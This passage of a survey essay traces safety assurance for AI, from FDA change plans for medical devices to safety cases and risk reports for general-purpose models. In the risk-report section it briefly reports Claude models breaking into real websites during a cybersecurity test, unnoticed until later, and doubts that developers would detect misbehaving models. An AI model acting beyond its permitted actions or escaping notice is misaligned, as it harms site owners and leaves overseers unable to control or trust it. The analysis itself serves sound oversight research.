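3. *Performance evaluation:* the measurements, statistical tests and acceptance limits. The maker compares the new version with both the original and the most recent one.
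4. *Update procedures:* how it will install the update, inform users and monitor the results.

In the **impact assessment**, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, explains how the tests control the risks, and considers how the changes affect each other. For example, retraining a skin-lesion model and supporting a new phone camera might each be safe alone, but the retrained model might do badly on the new camera's images.

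A maker can release a change that is in its plan once it has followed the protocol and documented the change. If it departs from the protocol, it will probably need a new submission. In one of FDA's examples, a company retrains a model that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different method to establish the correct answers than the protocol specifies, so it can't release the update under its plan.

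The FDA will also consider plans for updates that software makes automatically, and it suggests that makers set boundaries on what these updates can change. Aviation regulators, by contrast, accept only fixed models, and networks that learn in flight remain experimental.

### A retraining example

One of FDA's examples is a model that monitors intensive care patients' vital signs and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. FDA leaves the limits as "y%" and "z%", so the numbers here are invented.

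Suppose that the original model detects 90% of unstable episodes and gives false alarms in 10% of recordings from stable patients. The plan allows an update only if it meets two conditions:

- The false-alarm rate is lower than the original's by more than chance could explain.
- Sensitivity is no more than 3 percentage points below the original 90%, with 95% confidence.

For the second condition, the maker tests the new model on n unstable episodes and measures a sensitivity of p. The lower confidence limit has to be above 87%:

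p − 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n) > 0.87

The table shows three possible results, assuming that the maker measures false alarms on 5,000 other recordings.

| Retrained model | Episodes detected | Lower limit | False alarms | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 895 of 1,000 (89.5%) | 87.9% | 8% | Release |
| B | 179 of 200 (89.5%) | 85.9% | 8% | Do not release |
| C | 880 of 1,000 (88.0%) | 86.3% | 5% | Do not release |

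Model B may be as good as model A, but its test was too small to show this. Model C has the fewest false alarms, and a hospital might prefer it, but the maker agreed in advance not to accept that trade-off.

Comparing each update with the original model limits the total loss across updates. If the maker compared each version only with the one before, five updates could each lose one percentage point and still pass, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 85%. Reusing a minimum from the original trial can be an even weaker check. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists an eye-screening device that had to exceed a sensitivity of 82% and achieved 93%. If a change plan used the same minimum, an update could lose ten points and still pass.

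The maker also can't keep retesting until a model passes by chance. A model with a true sensitivity of exactly 87% has about a 5% chance of passing. If the maker tried 20 such models, each on new data, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. FDA therefore wants makers to record failures and withhold the change, unless they find a cause unrelated to the plan.

Finally, FDA considers a case where the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. This might be more valuable than reducing false alarms, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new submission before it can advertise this ability.

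Unlike the automotive standards, this process produces specific thresholds that a regulator has reviewed, though the maker still proposes them. A limit of 3 percentage points allows the device to miss up to 30 more of every 1,000 emergencies. Deciding whether fewer false alarms justify that requires judgment.

### The number of devices and their evidence

The FDA's public list of AI devices begins in 1995, the year the agency approved PAPNET. The update of 4 September 2026 brought the total to 1,614 devices, none of which uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). About three-quarters are in radiology.

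Most AI-based devices reached the market by a less demanding route than PAPNET's. In July 2025, FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 devices, 96% of which the FDA had cleared as "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market. This route does not necessarily require a new trial with patients, though it can be reasonable for a small change to a well-tested product. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) cites research in *JAMA Health Forum* on gaps in the evidence for these devices.

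A chain of such comparisons could also end with a device very different from the one originally tested. The 2022 law limits this for devices with change plans. A competitor must compare its product with the version that FDA reviewed, not a version the maker has since updated under its plan.

### Performance drift after release

A fixed model can become less accurate when its surroundings change, for instance when a hospital buys new scanners or begins treating older patients. This is called performance drift. A change plan can include retraining to correct it, but somebody has to notice the drift first.

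That is difficult for the same reason that PAPNET was difficult to evaluate. Suppose the device's sensitivity falls from 88% to 80% in the clinic where 10% of patients have retinopathy. It now misses 20 patients in every 1,000 instead of 12. The share of patients it refers falls only from 17.7% to 16.9%, and the missed patients go home with a reassuring result. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall in sensitivity, specialists would have to examine about 1,300 patients whom the device had cleared.

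FDA expects makers to monitor safety and performance as they update a device. Its guidance also suggests questions for them to answer, such as how they will detect worse results in particular groups of patients and whether they can return to an earlier version. The guidance is not binding, and most devices don't need a change plan if their makers don't change the model.

In September 2025, FDA asked for advice on how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice. Congress has since told the agency to report whether it needs new powers to oversee performance and patient safety after release. The Congressional Research Service reports that some people think existing device law is a poor fit for AI, while others think it is flexible enough. More monitoring would not necessarily require new powers, since the 2022 law already lets FDA require makers with a change plan to report when a device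 does not work as intended under that plan.

FDA is also considering monitoring for generative AI devices. Its 2026 discussion paper proposes testing them on benchmarks, confirming the results in clinical use, and monitoring them based on their risk, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*.

### Clinical trials and hazard-based arguments

A clinical trial measures how often a device gives the right result for a sample of patients. It suits a learned component because nobody has to explain how the model works, and it covers the camera, the staff and the patients as well as the software. It can also show whether the device helps. A hazard-based argument, by contrast, must address each way the device could cause harm.

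A clinical trial and a safety analysis can lead to different conclusions about the same device. IDx-DR missed about 12% of the 195 people with the disease, but that average does not show whether the people it missed had moderate damage or were close to losing their sight. Suppose only ten of the 195 had the most severe form and the device detected all ten. At 95% confidence, its true miss rate for such patients could still be as high as 26%. A safety engineer would treat a missed severe case as a separate hazard and look for more evidence about it. The engineer would also ask what happens if staff upload another patient's photographs, an error that might never occur during a trial.

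Besides relying on trials, FDA requires makers to manage risks, and the impact assessment in a change plan is partly a hazard analysis. But hazard analysis can also miss a device's shortcomings. It would have found little wrong with PAPNET, because the device's mistakes mostly left patients no worse off than they would have been without it. Only studies of real smears showed how few extra cases PAPNET might find.

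## Safety cases for general-purpose models

A large language model can summarise a contract, write software or answer a question about viruses, whereas PAPNET only looked for abnormal cells and Collins's network only recommends a cruising altitude. Developers release such a model without knowing everything people will do with it. Since about 2023, developers and government institutes have been working out how to argue that these models are safe.

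Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under this voluntary policy, a model with certain dangerous capabilities needs stronger safeguards, so the company has to establish whether each new model has them. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues proposed in *Safety Cases* that developers justify decisions about a model's safety with safety cases, which Britain's nuclear industry had adopted in 1965. They described four kinds of argument a developer can make: that the model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls around it would prevent one, that it will behave well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

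Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, made safety cases a research topic that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety policies. Early proposals were modest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) sketched a case for a current model but did not claim that a case built this way would be sound.

### The inability argument

The inability argument is the simplest of the four, because a developer who can show that a model can't do something dangerous doesn't have to predict whether it would. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) worked through an example for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They asked whether a model could bring a technical person without security expertise up to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. Testers can't let anyone attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, which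 are practice problems that require similar skills.

The argument holds only if all of these claims are true:

| Claim | Possible evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified the easiest ways to cause serious harm with the model | Published research, outside experts | Governments keep some methods of attack secret |
| The proxy tasks cover the real task | Expert opinion, experiments with people | The developer picks tasks that the model does badly |
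| The pass mark matches a real level of skill | Scores of people with known skills | Volunteers lack a real attacker's motives and constraints |
| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Records of the tools, prompts and extra training they tried | Somebody else has better tools or data |
| The model scored below the pass mark | Test results, an independent check | The testers made mistakes |
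| The model will remain incapable while people use it | Monitoring, repeated tests | Users connect it to new tools |

Suppose that the person solves 6 of 40 problems alone and 10 with the model's help, while an apprentice solves 16. The model passes as safe because 10 is below 16. If a user later gives the model better tools and the assisted score rises to 17, the testers had underestimated the model. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting a cautious limit to allow for this. With a limit of 8, the score of 10 would have ruled out the inability argument from the start.

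A developer who is 90% sure of each of the six claims, and whose doubts are independent, is only 53% sure that all six are true (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). If any claim is false, the argument no longer supports its conclusion, though the model may still be safe. The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues list assigning probabilities as future work.

The weakest claim is probably that the proxy tasks cover the real one. Developers can bring out more of a model's ability by spending more time and money on testing. But to show that a model that fails the proxy tasks would also be no help in a real attack, they need to know what real attackers find difficult, and experiments with volunteers provide only part of that knowledge.

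### Anthropic's argument and METR's review

By 2026 the claim that models fail the tests was also becoming hard to support. In February, Anthropic (2026) said that showing a model had not reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgements than the company would like.

Anthropic published its first Risk Report under the current version of its policy that month. In one section, it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, examines the evidence in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

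The model had reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

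Five employees initially chose other answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR also questioned what the survey could prove. Anthropic used the automation of AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons development, but did not argue that AI research would be automated first. It was therefore unclear whether this proxy covered those fields. METR added that a model could dangerously speed up AI research without replacing every researcher.

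METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had tested the model itself, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report (METR, 2026).

### York's BIG argument

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, object to judging a model apart from its surroundings. A model might give a non-expert information about a biological weapon, for example, but harm also requires a person who wants to use it and can get the materials. The York researchers therefore place the model's safety within the system and society that use it. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded", and the argument has four connected parts:

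- **Ethics:** the benefits and remaining risks are fairly distributed, and no group bears risk without any benefit.
- **System:** the product or service controls its hazards, for example through monitoring and human oversight.
- **Purpose-specific model:** a model trained for one task meets its safety requirements, as in AMLAS.
- **General-purpose model:** each dangerous capability is either absent or under sufficient control.

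A hospital that builds an assistant on a language model would need the ethics, system and general-purpose parts. If it adapted the model to recommend treatments, it would also need the purpose-specific part.

In the AI model for treating sepsis, the hazard doctors identified was a sudden change in the dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. The original model recommended large changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers changed the model's inputs and penalised large changes during training, which reduced the figure to 8%. They could trace the hazard to the training method because doctors could say which change in dose was dangerous.

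A safety case is harder to make when nobody has chosen the model's task. The BIG argument allows for a separate system argument for each use, but the developer of a popular chatbot could not write one for every use. The part of the argument that covers general-purpose models also adapts the structure that Clymer and colleagues proposed, so it still relies on proxy tasks to show that a model is incapable of causing serious harm. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that research on these arguments is at an early stage and has not been independently scrutinised.

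### The 2026 templates

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and sorts the parts of a safety case into types that can overlap. It then builds reusable templates from these types and applies the approach to an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts.

| Part | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Assertion | The system is at least as safe as its previous version |
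| Claim | Constraint | The system is safe when authorised staff use it with text from internal sources |
| Claim | Capability | The system cannot connect to the internet |
| Argument | Demonstrative | Several layers of safeguards each meet their criteria |
| Argument | Comparative | The system makes no more errors than a person |
| Argument | Causal | The developers found the cause of a failure and removed it |
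| Argument | Risk-based | The estimated risk is below an agreed limit |
| Argument | Normative | The developers followed a recognised standard |

Evidence in safety cases for general-purpose models can include tests, comparisons with other systems, expert judgement, mathematical proofs, risk models, records from real use and studies of a model's inner workings.

The review found that many existing cases claim a system is no worse than a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is. When the baseline is the previous version, small losses in safety can add up, as with updates to medical devices. Many cases also omit how independent or recent their evidence is, and at most about 10% of the studies connect claims to monitoring after release. Lee and colleagues therefore require each template to state its comparisons or thresholds, the quality of evidence it needs, and which changes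 trigger a new assessment.

### What carries over from engineering

A language model developer can state a claim, support it with evidence and ask an outsider to look for mistakes, much as an aircraft manufacturer does. Other parts of an engineering safety case apply less well to language models.

| Element | Engineered system | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Defined limits, such as daylight and a hard runway | Almost any request, with whatever tools the user connects |
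| Hazards | Engineers derive them from the system's intended functions | Developers discover some capabilities only after training |
| Failure rate | A number, such as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Usually a judgement, such as "very low" |
| Changes | The approved version stays fixed, or changes follow a plan | The supplier may update a model without telling the companies that use it |

A failure rate averaged over ordinary users does not show how likely a model is to fail for somebody who is trying to make it fail. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 versions of a request, somebody who asks once will almost certainly get a safe answer, but somebody who tries 30,000 independent versions has a 95% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer.

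The possible harm is also hard to put into a calculation, because if the harm is the end of humanity, even a tiny probability seems unacceptable. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point to the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a developer keeps reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Somebody still has to decide what is disproportionate when the benefits go to the developer's customers and the risk falls on everyone.

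### Does the name promise too much?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, also at York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without much of the method. The early proposals justify safety cases by their record in industries such as nuclear power. If developers leave out what those industries do, that record doesn't support their approach.

Their main objection is that the AI versions concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. For an aircraft, tests only add to the evidence from its design. A case for a language model would also have to explain choices made before and during training, such as whether to remove information about weapons from the data. Without that explanation, the case rests only on the developer having looked for problems and found none.

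Feakins and colleagues also find that the cyberattack template offers evidence for a claim about new kinds of attack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The evidence is mostly plans to monitor for such attacks and respond. Monitoring may help a developer notice a new attack, but it can't show that the model is unable to assist with one. Goemans and colleagues themselves warn that harm could occur before anyone responds, and that developers have strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a model.

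Feakins and colleagues report a different criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted safety cases because the approach seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works, so the engineering record does not settle the disagreement.

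Developers already release models because the models did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the template by Goemans and colleagues makes the reasoning behind that decision visible. Goemans and colleagues do not claim that the template guarantees safety, but they expect even an imperfect case to make the reasoning more rigorous and to show where people disagree.

METR's review supports both sides. METR could identify the survey's faults because Anthropic had said which evidence its conclusion depended on. But Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low" mainly from a survey that could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% one. The critics are right that "safety case" suggests more rigour than this. Their comparison with aircraft is a little harsh, though, because nobody can design a language model's capabilities in advance as engineers design a brake. The safety argument therefore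 has to depend more on tests of the finished model, however carefully the developer trained it.

### What outsiders can check in 2026

Developers often publish system cards, which describe a new model's test results and safeguards. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic also argues that the overall risk is at a particular level. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company publishes a report every three to six months. Each report covers the threats, the evidence, the safeguards and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and another company officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

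The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and omits so much that readers could not judge the report's conclusion. People in Anthropic's own governance decide whether both conditions apply. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can also request a review.

It had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blogger's commentary on the 186-page document. Part of the report concerns misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that comes from the model itself and is not an honest mistake. For each type of misalignment, it breaks the risk down like this:

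risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Engineers use similar formulas for driverless taxis and camera networks, but they can estimate the terms of those formulas by counting failures in tests. Mowshowitz accepts that this formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. He also doubts the report's assurance that Anthropic would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. Claude models had broken into real websites in three incidents during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records.

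The August report raised its assessment of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes Anthropic as saying that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that the incidents had made it less certain. Readers can't tell how much greater a "low" risk is than a "very low" one, whereas each step in severity in the FAA's table changes the tolerated failure rate by a factor of 100.

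The reports reveal facts that outsiders could not have discovered, such as the missing filters mentioned in that headline. The August report also contains a review by Claude, which had access to internal messages, documents and code. Most outsiders get less access than that, but the review is not independent, because Claude is one of the Anthropic models it covers.

METR has come closest to an independent check. It saw the passages that Anthropic (2025) removed from the public version of a pilot report, and it received confidential details of the survey for the February 2026 report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the 2026 review but did not remove anything. METR wants to end such vetoes. An aviation regulator can keep an aircraft on the ground until the evidence is good enough, whereas METR published its review of Opus 4.6 in May 2026, after the public had been using the model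 for months.

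## What the cases share, where they differ and what dating them shows

When METR reviewed Anthropic's survey in 2026, it had to judge how much an outsider can conclude from a developer's own evidence. The Lloyd's Register assessors faced the same question in the 1990s. Most overviews of the field would not connect the two cases, because they sort methods by technique and pay little attention to dates.

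Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues, safety engineers at the University of São Paulo, tried to include the dates in *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems* (2022). They criticised an earlier review by Siedel and colleagues for not exploring how the field had changed over time, and made much the same criticism of a review by Zhang and colleagues.

### How the 2022 review counted

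On 26 August 2022 the team searched five databases for peer-reviewed papers. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain a safety term such as "hazard analysis" or "safety case", a word such as "method" or "framework", and an AI term. The search found 5,090 papers. The team checked these by hand, discarded 4,112 and sorted the other 978 into categories that could overlap.

| Subject | Papers |
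|---|---|
| AI as a tool for analysing the safety of other systems | 414 |
| AI in a safety-critical function, with no assessment of its safety | 487 |
| Assurance that the AI itself is safe | 329 |
| Background on AI in modern industry | 32 |
| AI in security functions that could affect safety | 29 |

They then read in full the 329 papers on assuring AI and scored each from 0 to 6. They rated the 144 papers that scored at least 4 as highly relevant.

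The earliest of the 329 dates from 1994. The search found none from 1995 to 2002 and at most four in any year until 2015, but 84 in 2021. Scaling the count for the first eight months of 2022 to a full year gives about 72, so growth may have paused.

### Three waves and two surges

Silva Neto and colleagues describe three waves of research on AI and safety. In the first, from the mid-1980s through the 1990s, expert systems helped people make decisions, at first mainly in nuclear plants. In the early 2000s, machine learning began to replace expert systems, and researchers increasingly put AI inside the control loop, as York did with its engine controller. The third wave began in 2009 and strengthened from 2016, as cheaper sensors and computing power made deep learning practical.

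The reviewers' counts of papers show only two surges, one from 2008 to 2014 and a much larger one from 2016. Both fall within the third wave, and the first two waves involved too few papers to register as surges. The waves are compatible with these counts because they describe what researchers used AI for, and a change of use can begin with a handful of papers. But the waves depend more on the reviewers' judgement. One of their earliest second-wave examples, a 2001 network that learned from videos of human drivers when it was safe to change lanes, still only advised the driver.

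Most papers in the 2008–2014 surge either used AI as an analysis tool or put it in a critical function without assessing whether it was safe. Research on assurance grew quickly only after 2014.

### The five approaches

The review groups methods for assuring AI into five approaches. The last column of the table matches them with the most similar cases.

| Approach | Main advantage | Main difficulty | Similar case |
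|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box testing | Nobody has to understand the model's inner workings | Tests cannot cover enough situations for strict targets | Driverless taxis |
| Safety envelopes | Engineers can assure the envelope by conventional methods | Safe limits are hard to define and can waste performance | NASA's F-15 |
| Fail-safe AI, designed so that unsafe outputs are impossible or the system can recover from them | The argument often has a mathematical basis | The calculations are slow even for fairly simple models | ACAS Xu |
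| Explainable AI with analysis of the model's inner workings | Reviewers can follow the reasoning | Large networks remain opaque | York's constrained network |
| An assurance process for the whole lifecycle | It covers data and operation, and can combine the other approaches | Few developers have tried the proposals in practice | AMLAS, aviation's rules |

The studies behind the table show how serious these difficulties are. In one set of black-box tests, an unmanned vehicle driving a 100-metre path with obstacles collided in nearly 1% of scenarios, far too often for certification. A method that generated safety envelopes for a mobile robot still let the robot break some of its safety requirements. An aircraft collision-avoidance system with a fail-safe design needed hundreds of gigabytes of tables for its fallback controller, whereas researchers had built the ACAS Xu networks because 2 GB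 of tables was already a concern. A study of AI that helps decide when to remove an intensive care patient's breathing tube concluded that explanations help but cannot ensure safety by themselves.

The process proposals have a different weakness. Adding a step to a diagram is much easier than finding out whether the step makes a system safer. The review describes lifecycles with 5, 8, 11 and 12 steps from different research groups, several of which gave no practical example.

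The approaches also overlap. The review classifies the simplex architecture as fail-safe AI, although that architecture relies on a conventional controller much as a safety envelope relies on conventional limits. York's network appears under both explainable AI and lifecycle processes.

Researchers mostly studied the techniques that developers were already using, even though these were among the hardest to assure. Of the 144 highly rated papers, 78 were specifically about neural networks or deep learning. Only two explicitly developed safety-critical AI with decision trees, whose reasoning a reviewer can read directly.

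### Surveys without a timeline

Other surveys are organised for readers who need a method now. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) sorted 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 into six topics, including robustness, uncertainty and verification. It was meant as a snapshot of recent work, with an emphasis on transport. Perez Cerrolaza et al. (2023) called the literature "vast and fragmented" and organised their survey of industry and transport by challenges, techniques and methods. Wang and Chung (2022) selected 92 papers from 3,087 for *Artificial intelligence in safety-critical systems*.

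These surveys can make an old idea look new, though a developer choosing a verification tool would find them more useful than a history. Wäschle and colleagues divide methods for automated driving into "classical" ones from established standards and "new" ones designed for AI. Aston's novelty detection fits neither group well, because it was designed for neural networks but dates from the 1990s.

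*Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) tracked research over time using 224 studies of safety cases from 2012 to 2022. Some of these studies cover systems without AI, and the period ends before most of the work on general-purpose models.

The counts that reach 2025 or 2026 cover narrower subjects. Lee and colleagues collected their 112 studies of safety cases in August 2025 and found few from before 2020 and a sharp rise from 2024. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) covers the monitoring of models in use, whether or not safety depends on them. Its cumulative total rose from 2 sources in 2017 to 94 in 2026, though the count for 2026 is incomplete. Both papers suggest that interest kept growing after 2022, but we can't add their totals to those of the 2022 review because they count different things.

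### The cases side by side

| Case | Period | Role of the AI | Main evidence | Form of argument | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's Register and Aston | 1990s | Advises clinicians; engine prototype | Data checks, statistical tests | Assessment against guidelines | Advice and trials |
| York's constrained network | 2002–2007 | Controls a simulated engine | Analysis of readable rules | Safety argument based on hazards | A few inputs |
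| NASA's F-15 | 1999–2009 | Helps control a crewed jet | Simulation, flight tests | Safety envelope | Test flights |
| ACAS Xu networks | 2017–2026 | Advise a drone when to turn | Mathematical proofs | Proof of stated properties | Research only |
| Road-vehicle standards | 2011–2026 | Assists the driver or drives | Hazard analysis, data, tests | Compliance and an assurance argument | Defined driving conditions |
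| Driverless taxis | 2016–2026 | Drives with nobody at the wheel | Simulation, road tests, crash records | Safety case | Chosen areas and roads |
| AMLAS | 2021–2026 | Varies, for example detects pedestrians | Requirements, data, independent tests | Safety argument from patterns | Mainly offline learning |
| Aviation's rules | 2020–2026 | Advises pilots at first | Learning assurance, performance tests | Compliance with agreed objectives | Fixed models, no level A or B |
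| Medical devices | 1995–2026 | Rechecks or makes a diagnosis | Clinical studies | Regulator's review, sometimes with a change plan | Intended use |
| General-purpose models | 2023–2026 | Almost any task | Capability tests, expert judgement | Safety case or risk report | The developer's own policy |

In every case, people combined evidence about the AI with some restriction on how it could be used. Much of the assurance often came from the restriction. Questar's faults mattered less because clinicians made the decisions, and an unpredictable network was acceptable in the F-15 because the pilot could switch it off. General-purpose models have the weakest restrictions because users choose the task, so their developers have to make a much broader claim about the model itself.

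Outside control is not consistently stricter for AI systems with more responsibility. Collins needed the FAA's agreement on how to certify a network that suggests a cruising altitude to a pilot. Waymo decides for itself whether new software is good enough to drive passengers, and Anthropic decides whether its own risk assessment is adequate. The difference comes more from the law in each industry than from the evidence.

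### From advice to control

Across the waves, AI appears to have moved from advising people in the 1980s to controlling machines in the 2000s. Medicine followed the same order. PAPNET's results went to a person, who made the decision, whereas the later IDx-DR screens patients without a specialist looking at the images. In cars, driver-assistance systems came before driverless taxis. EASA plans the same sequence for aviation in its three levels.

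But these moves happened at different times. In 2003, Kurd and Kelly wrote that neural networks in safety-critical applications were typically restricted to advisory systems. NASA had already used one in an F-15's flight controls in 1999, but that was a research aircraft with a test pilot, so their description still fitted most systems in service. More than 20 years later, aviation's clearest example of an accepted certification method was also for an advisory system.

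Each industry therefore moves from advice to control at its own speed. An industry can start with advice even when another has already reached control, because the evidence does not transfer easily between industries. For example, Waymo's crash record does not help an aircraft manufacturer show that a neural network can find a runway.

### Ideas that return

Several methods have appeared more than once. Sometimes the later developers drew on the earlier work, and sometimes they may have reached a similar solution independently. A citation or an explicit statement is good evidence that they used the earlier work, but similarity alone doesn't establish it.

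| Earlier idea | Later idea | Evidence for a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop's novelty detection, 1994 | Aston's guidelines, 1997 | Documented: Aston recommended Bishop's method |
| Aston's guidelines, 1997 | York's safety criteria, 2003 | Documented: York cited and criticised Aston's work |
| Conventional V-shaped lifecycle | EASA's W-shaped process, 2020 | Documented: EASA describes it as an adaptation |
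| York's W-shaped lifecycle, 2003 | EASA's W-shaped process, 2020 | Likeness in name and shape |
| Safety bag in IEC 61508, late 1990s | Runtime monitors for learned components | Likeness in principle |
| Aston's novelty detection, 1997 | SMIRK's safety cage, 2022 | Likeness in purpose |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024 | ISO/PAS 8800, 2024 | Documented: ISO/PAS 8800 builds on the report's ideas |

The W-shaped lifecycle is the example most easily mistaken for evidence of influence. Kurd and Kelly published York's version in *Safety Lifecycle for Developing Safety Critical Artificial Neural Networks* (2003). It moves twice between readable rules and neural learning. EASA and Daedalean identified theirs in 2020, and EASA explains it as the classical V adapted to machine learning, so York's work isn't needed to explain the shape. Falcini and Lami of Italy's national research council drew another W for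 deep learning in cars.

The versions draw partly on related aviation standards. York's paper cites ARP 4761, the standard for aircraft safety assessment, while EASA and Daedalean started from its companion standard on aircraft development and from the standard for airborne software. Engineers who start with a V and then find that training needs its own cycle of requirements and tests could easily arrive at a W independently.

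Researchers were still using York's 2003 safety criteria 16 years later, when *Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (2019) cited them. AMLAS also came from York and uses the same notation for its arguments. This overlap in people and methods makes some influence likely, but AMLAS dropped the earlier work's central demand for evidence about individual neurons and weights.

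Silva Neto and colleagues describe York's network as an early example of explainable AI, although they acknowledge that explainable AI became a distinct research theme only in the mid-2010s. The label fits fairly well, because Kurd and Kelly made the network's rules readable so that engineers could analyse hazards, but it is not evidence that explainable AI researchers learned from York.

### Process and product evidence

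Opinion seems to swing between process and product evidence. Aston wanted both in 1997, and York gave priority to product evidence in 2003. EASA's learning assurance again emphasised process, particularly how developers handle data and training, and the FAA has since objected that the draft standard ED-324 concentrates too little on the finished model. Lee and colleagues also see safety cases shifting towards showing what a system does as well as how its developers designed it.

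The dates do not show a regular swing between the two kinds of evidence. AMLAS and EASA's first guidance both appeared in 2021 but gave them different weight. In 2022, Silva Neto and colleagues recommended a process-oriented method as the natural next step, while the FDA cleared an updated IDx-DR based on its measured accuracy.

The strictness of the safety target explains the differences better. The safety argument can rely mostly on product evidence when tests can show whether the system meets the target, as with a diagnostic aid. Tests cannot show this for an airliner's most critical functions, so regulators rely on process evidence, and critics then ask for measurements of the finished model. The disagreement returns whenever somebody wants to use a learned component for a function too critical to test adequately.

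Process guidance can also leave the developer with the hard part, which is working out how to meet the objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives but that no regulatory guidelines cover the tools and methods for meeting them. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* recommends some methods, but an applicant cannot tell from a research recommendation what a certification team will accept.

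### Restrictions on learning in service

The most persistent pattern is reluctance to let a system learn after approval. In 2003, Kurd and Kelly described a ban on learning in service as a simple way to keep a safety argument valid. York's constrained network and NASA's adaptive controller offered ways to allow learning within limits, but neither led to its general acceptance. TR 5469 allows continued learning only where the AI cannot affect the safety function, and the first edition of ED-324 is to cover only fixed models.

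The restriction has outlasted changes in technique because any change to the weights can invalidate earlier test results, whatever the model's size. Silva Neto and colleagues call for research on how often engineers should review the safety argument for a system that learns during operation.

The FDA's change plans, which can cover automatic updates, are the main exception. They move part of the approval from the model to the procedure for changing it. This works best when the manufacturer can get reliable answers for new test cases, such as diagnoses confirmed by a laboratory or specialist. When an aircraft has just been damaged, there is no time to collect a set of such cases.

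Research interest has meanwhile moved further from what regulators accept. More than 38% of the highly rated papers from the first eight months of 2022 featured reinforcement learning. ED-324 left the technique for a later edition, even though developers can train such a model in advance and freeze it so that it does not learn in service.

### What the counts miss

During the 2022 review's gap, from 1995 to 2002, Aston published its guidelines, and Morgan and Austin argued that existing verification methods would fail. Zhang and Li's review, *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), also cites a 1999 process for developing neural networks for critical applications. The gap therefore comes from the 2022 review's search terms and does not show that research stopped. It also affects who gets credit for the earliest work, because Silva Neto and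 colleagues call York's papers the first meaningful efforts to assure AI, although Aston's came several years earlier.

The terms a search excludes can be as important as those it includes. To avoid irrelevant results, the review's search rejected papers containing terms such as "drug", "insurance" or "asset". It could therefore reject a study of the AI Clinician for mentioning the drugs that the system recommends. Broad searches, by contrast, can return irrelevant papers. Tambon and colleagues' search for "certification" found a paper about predicting who would earn an educational certificate. A search of full texts returned a thesis because it contained the words "I certify that this thesis has been written by me".

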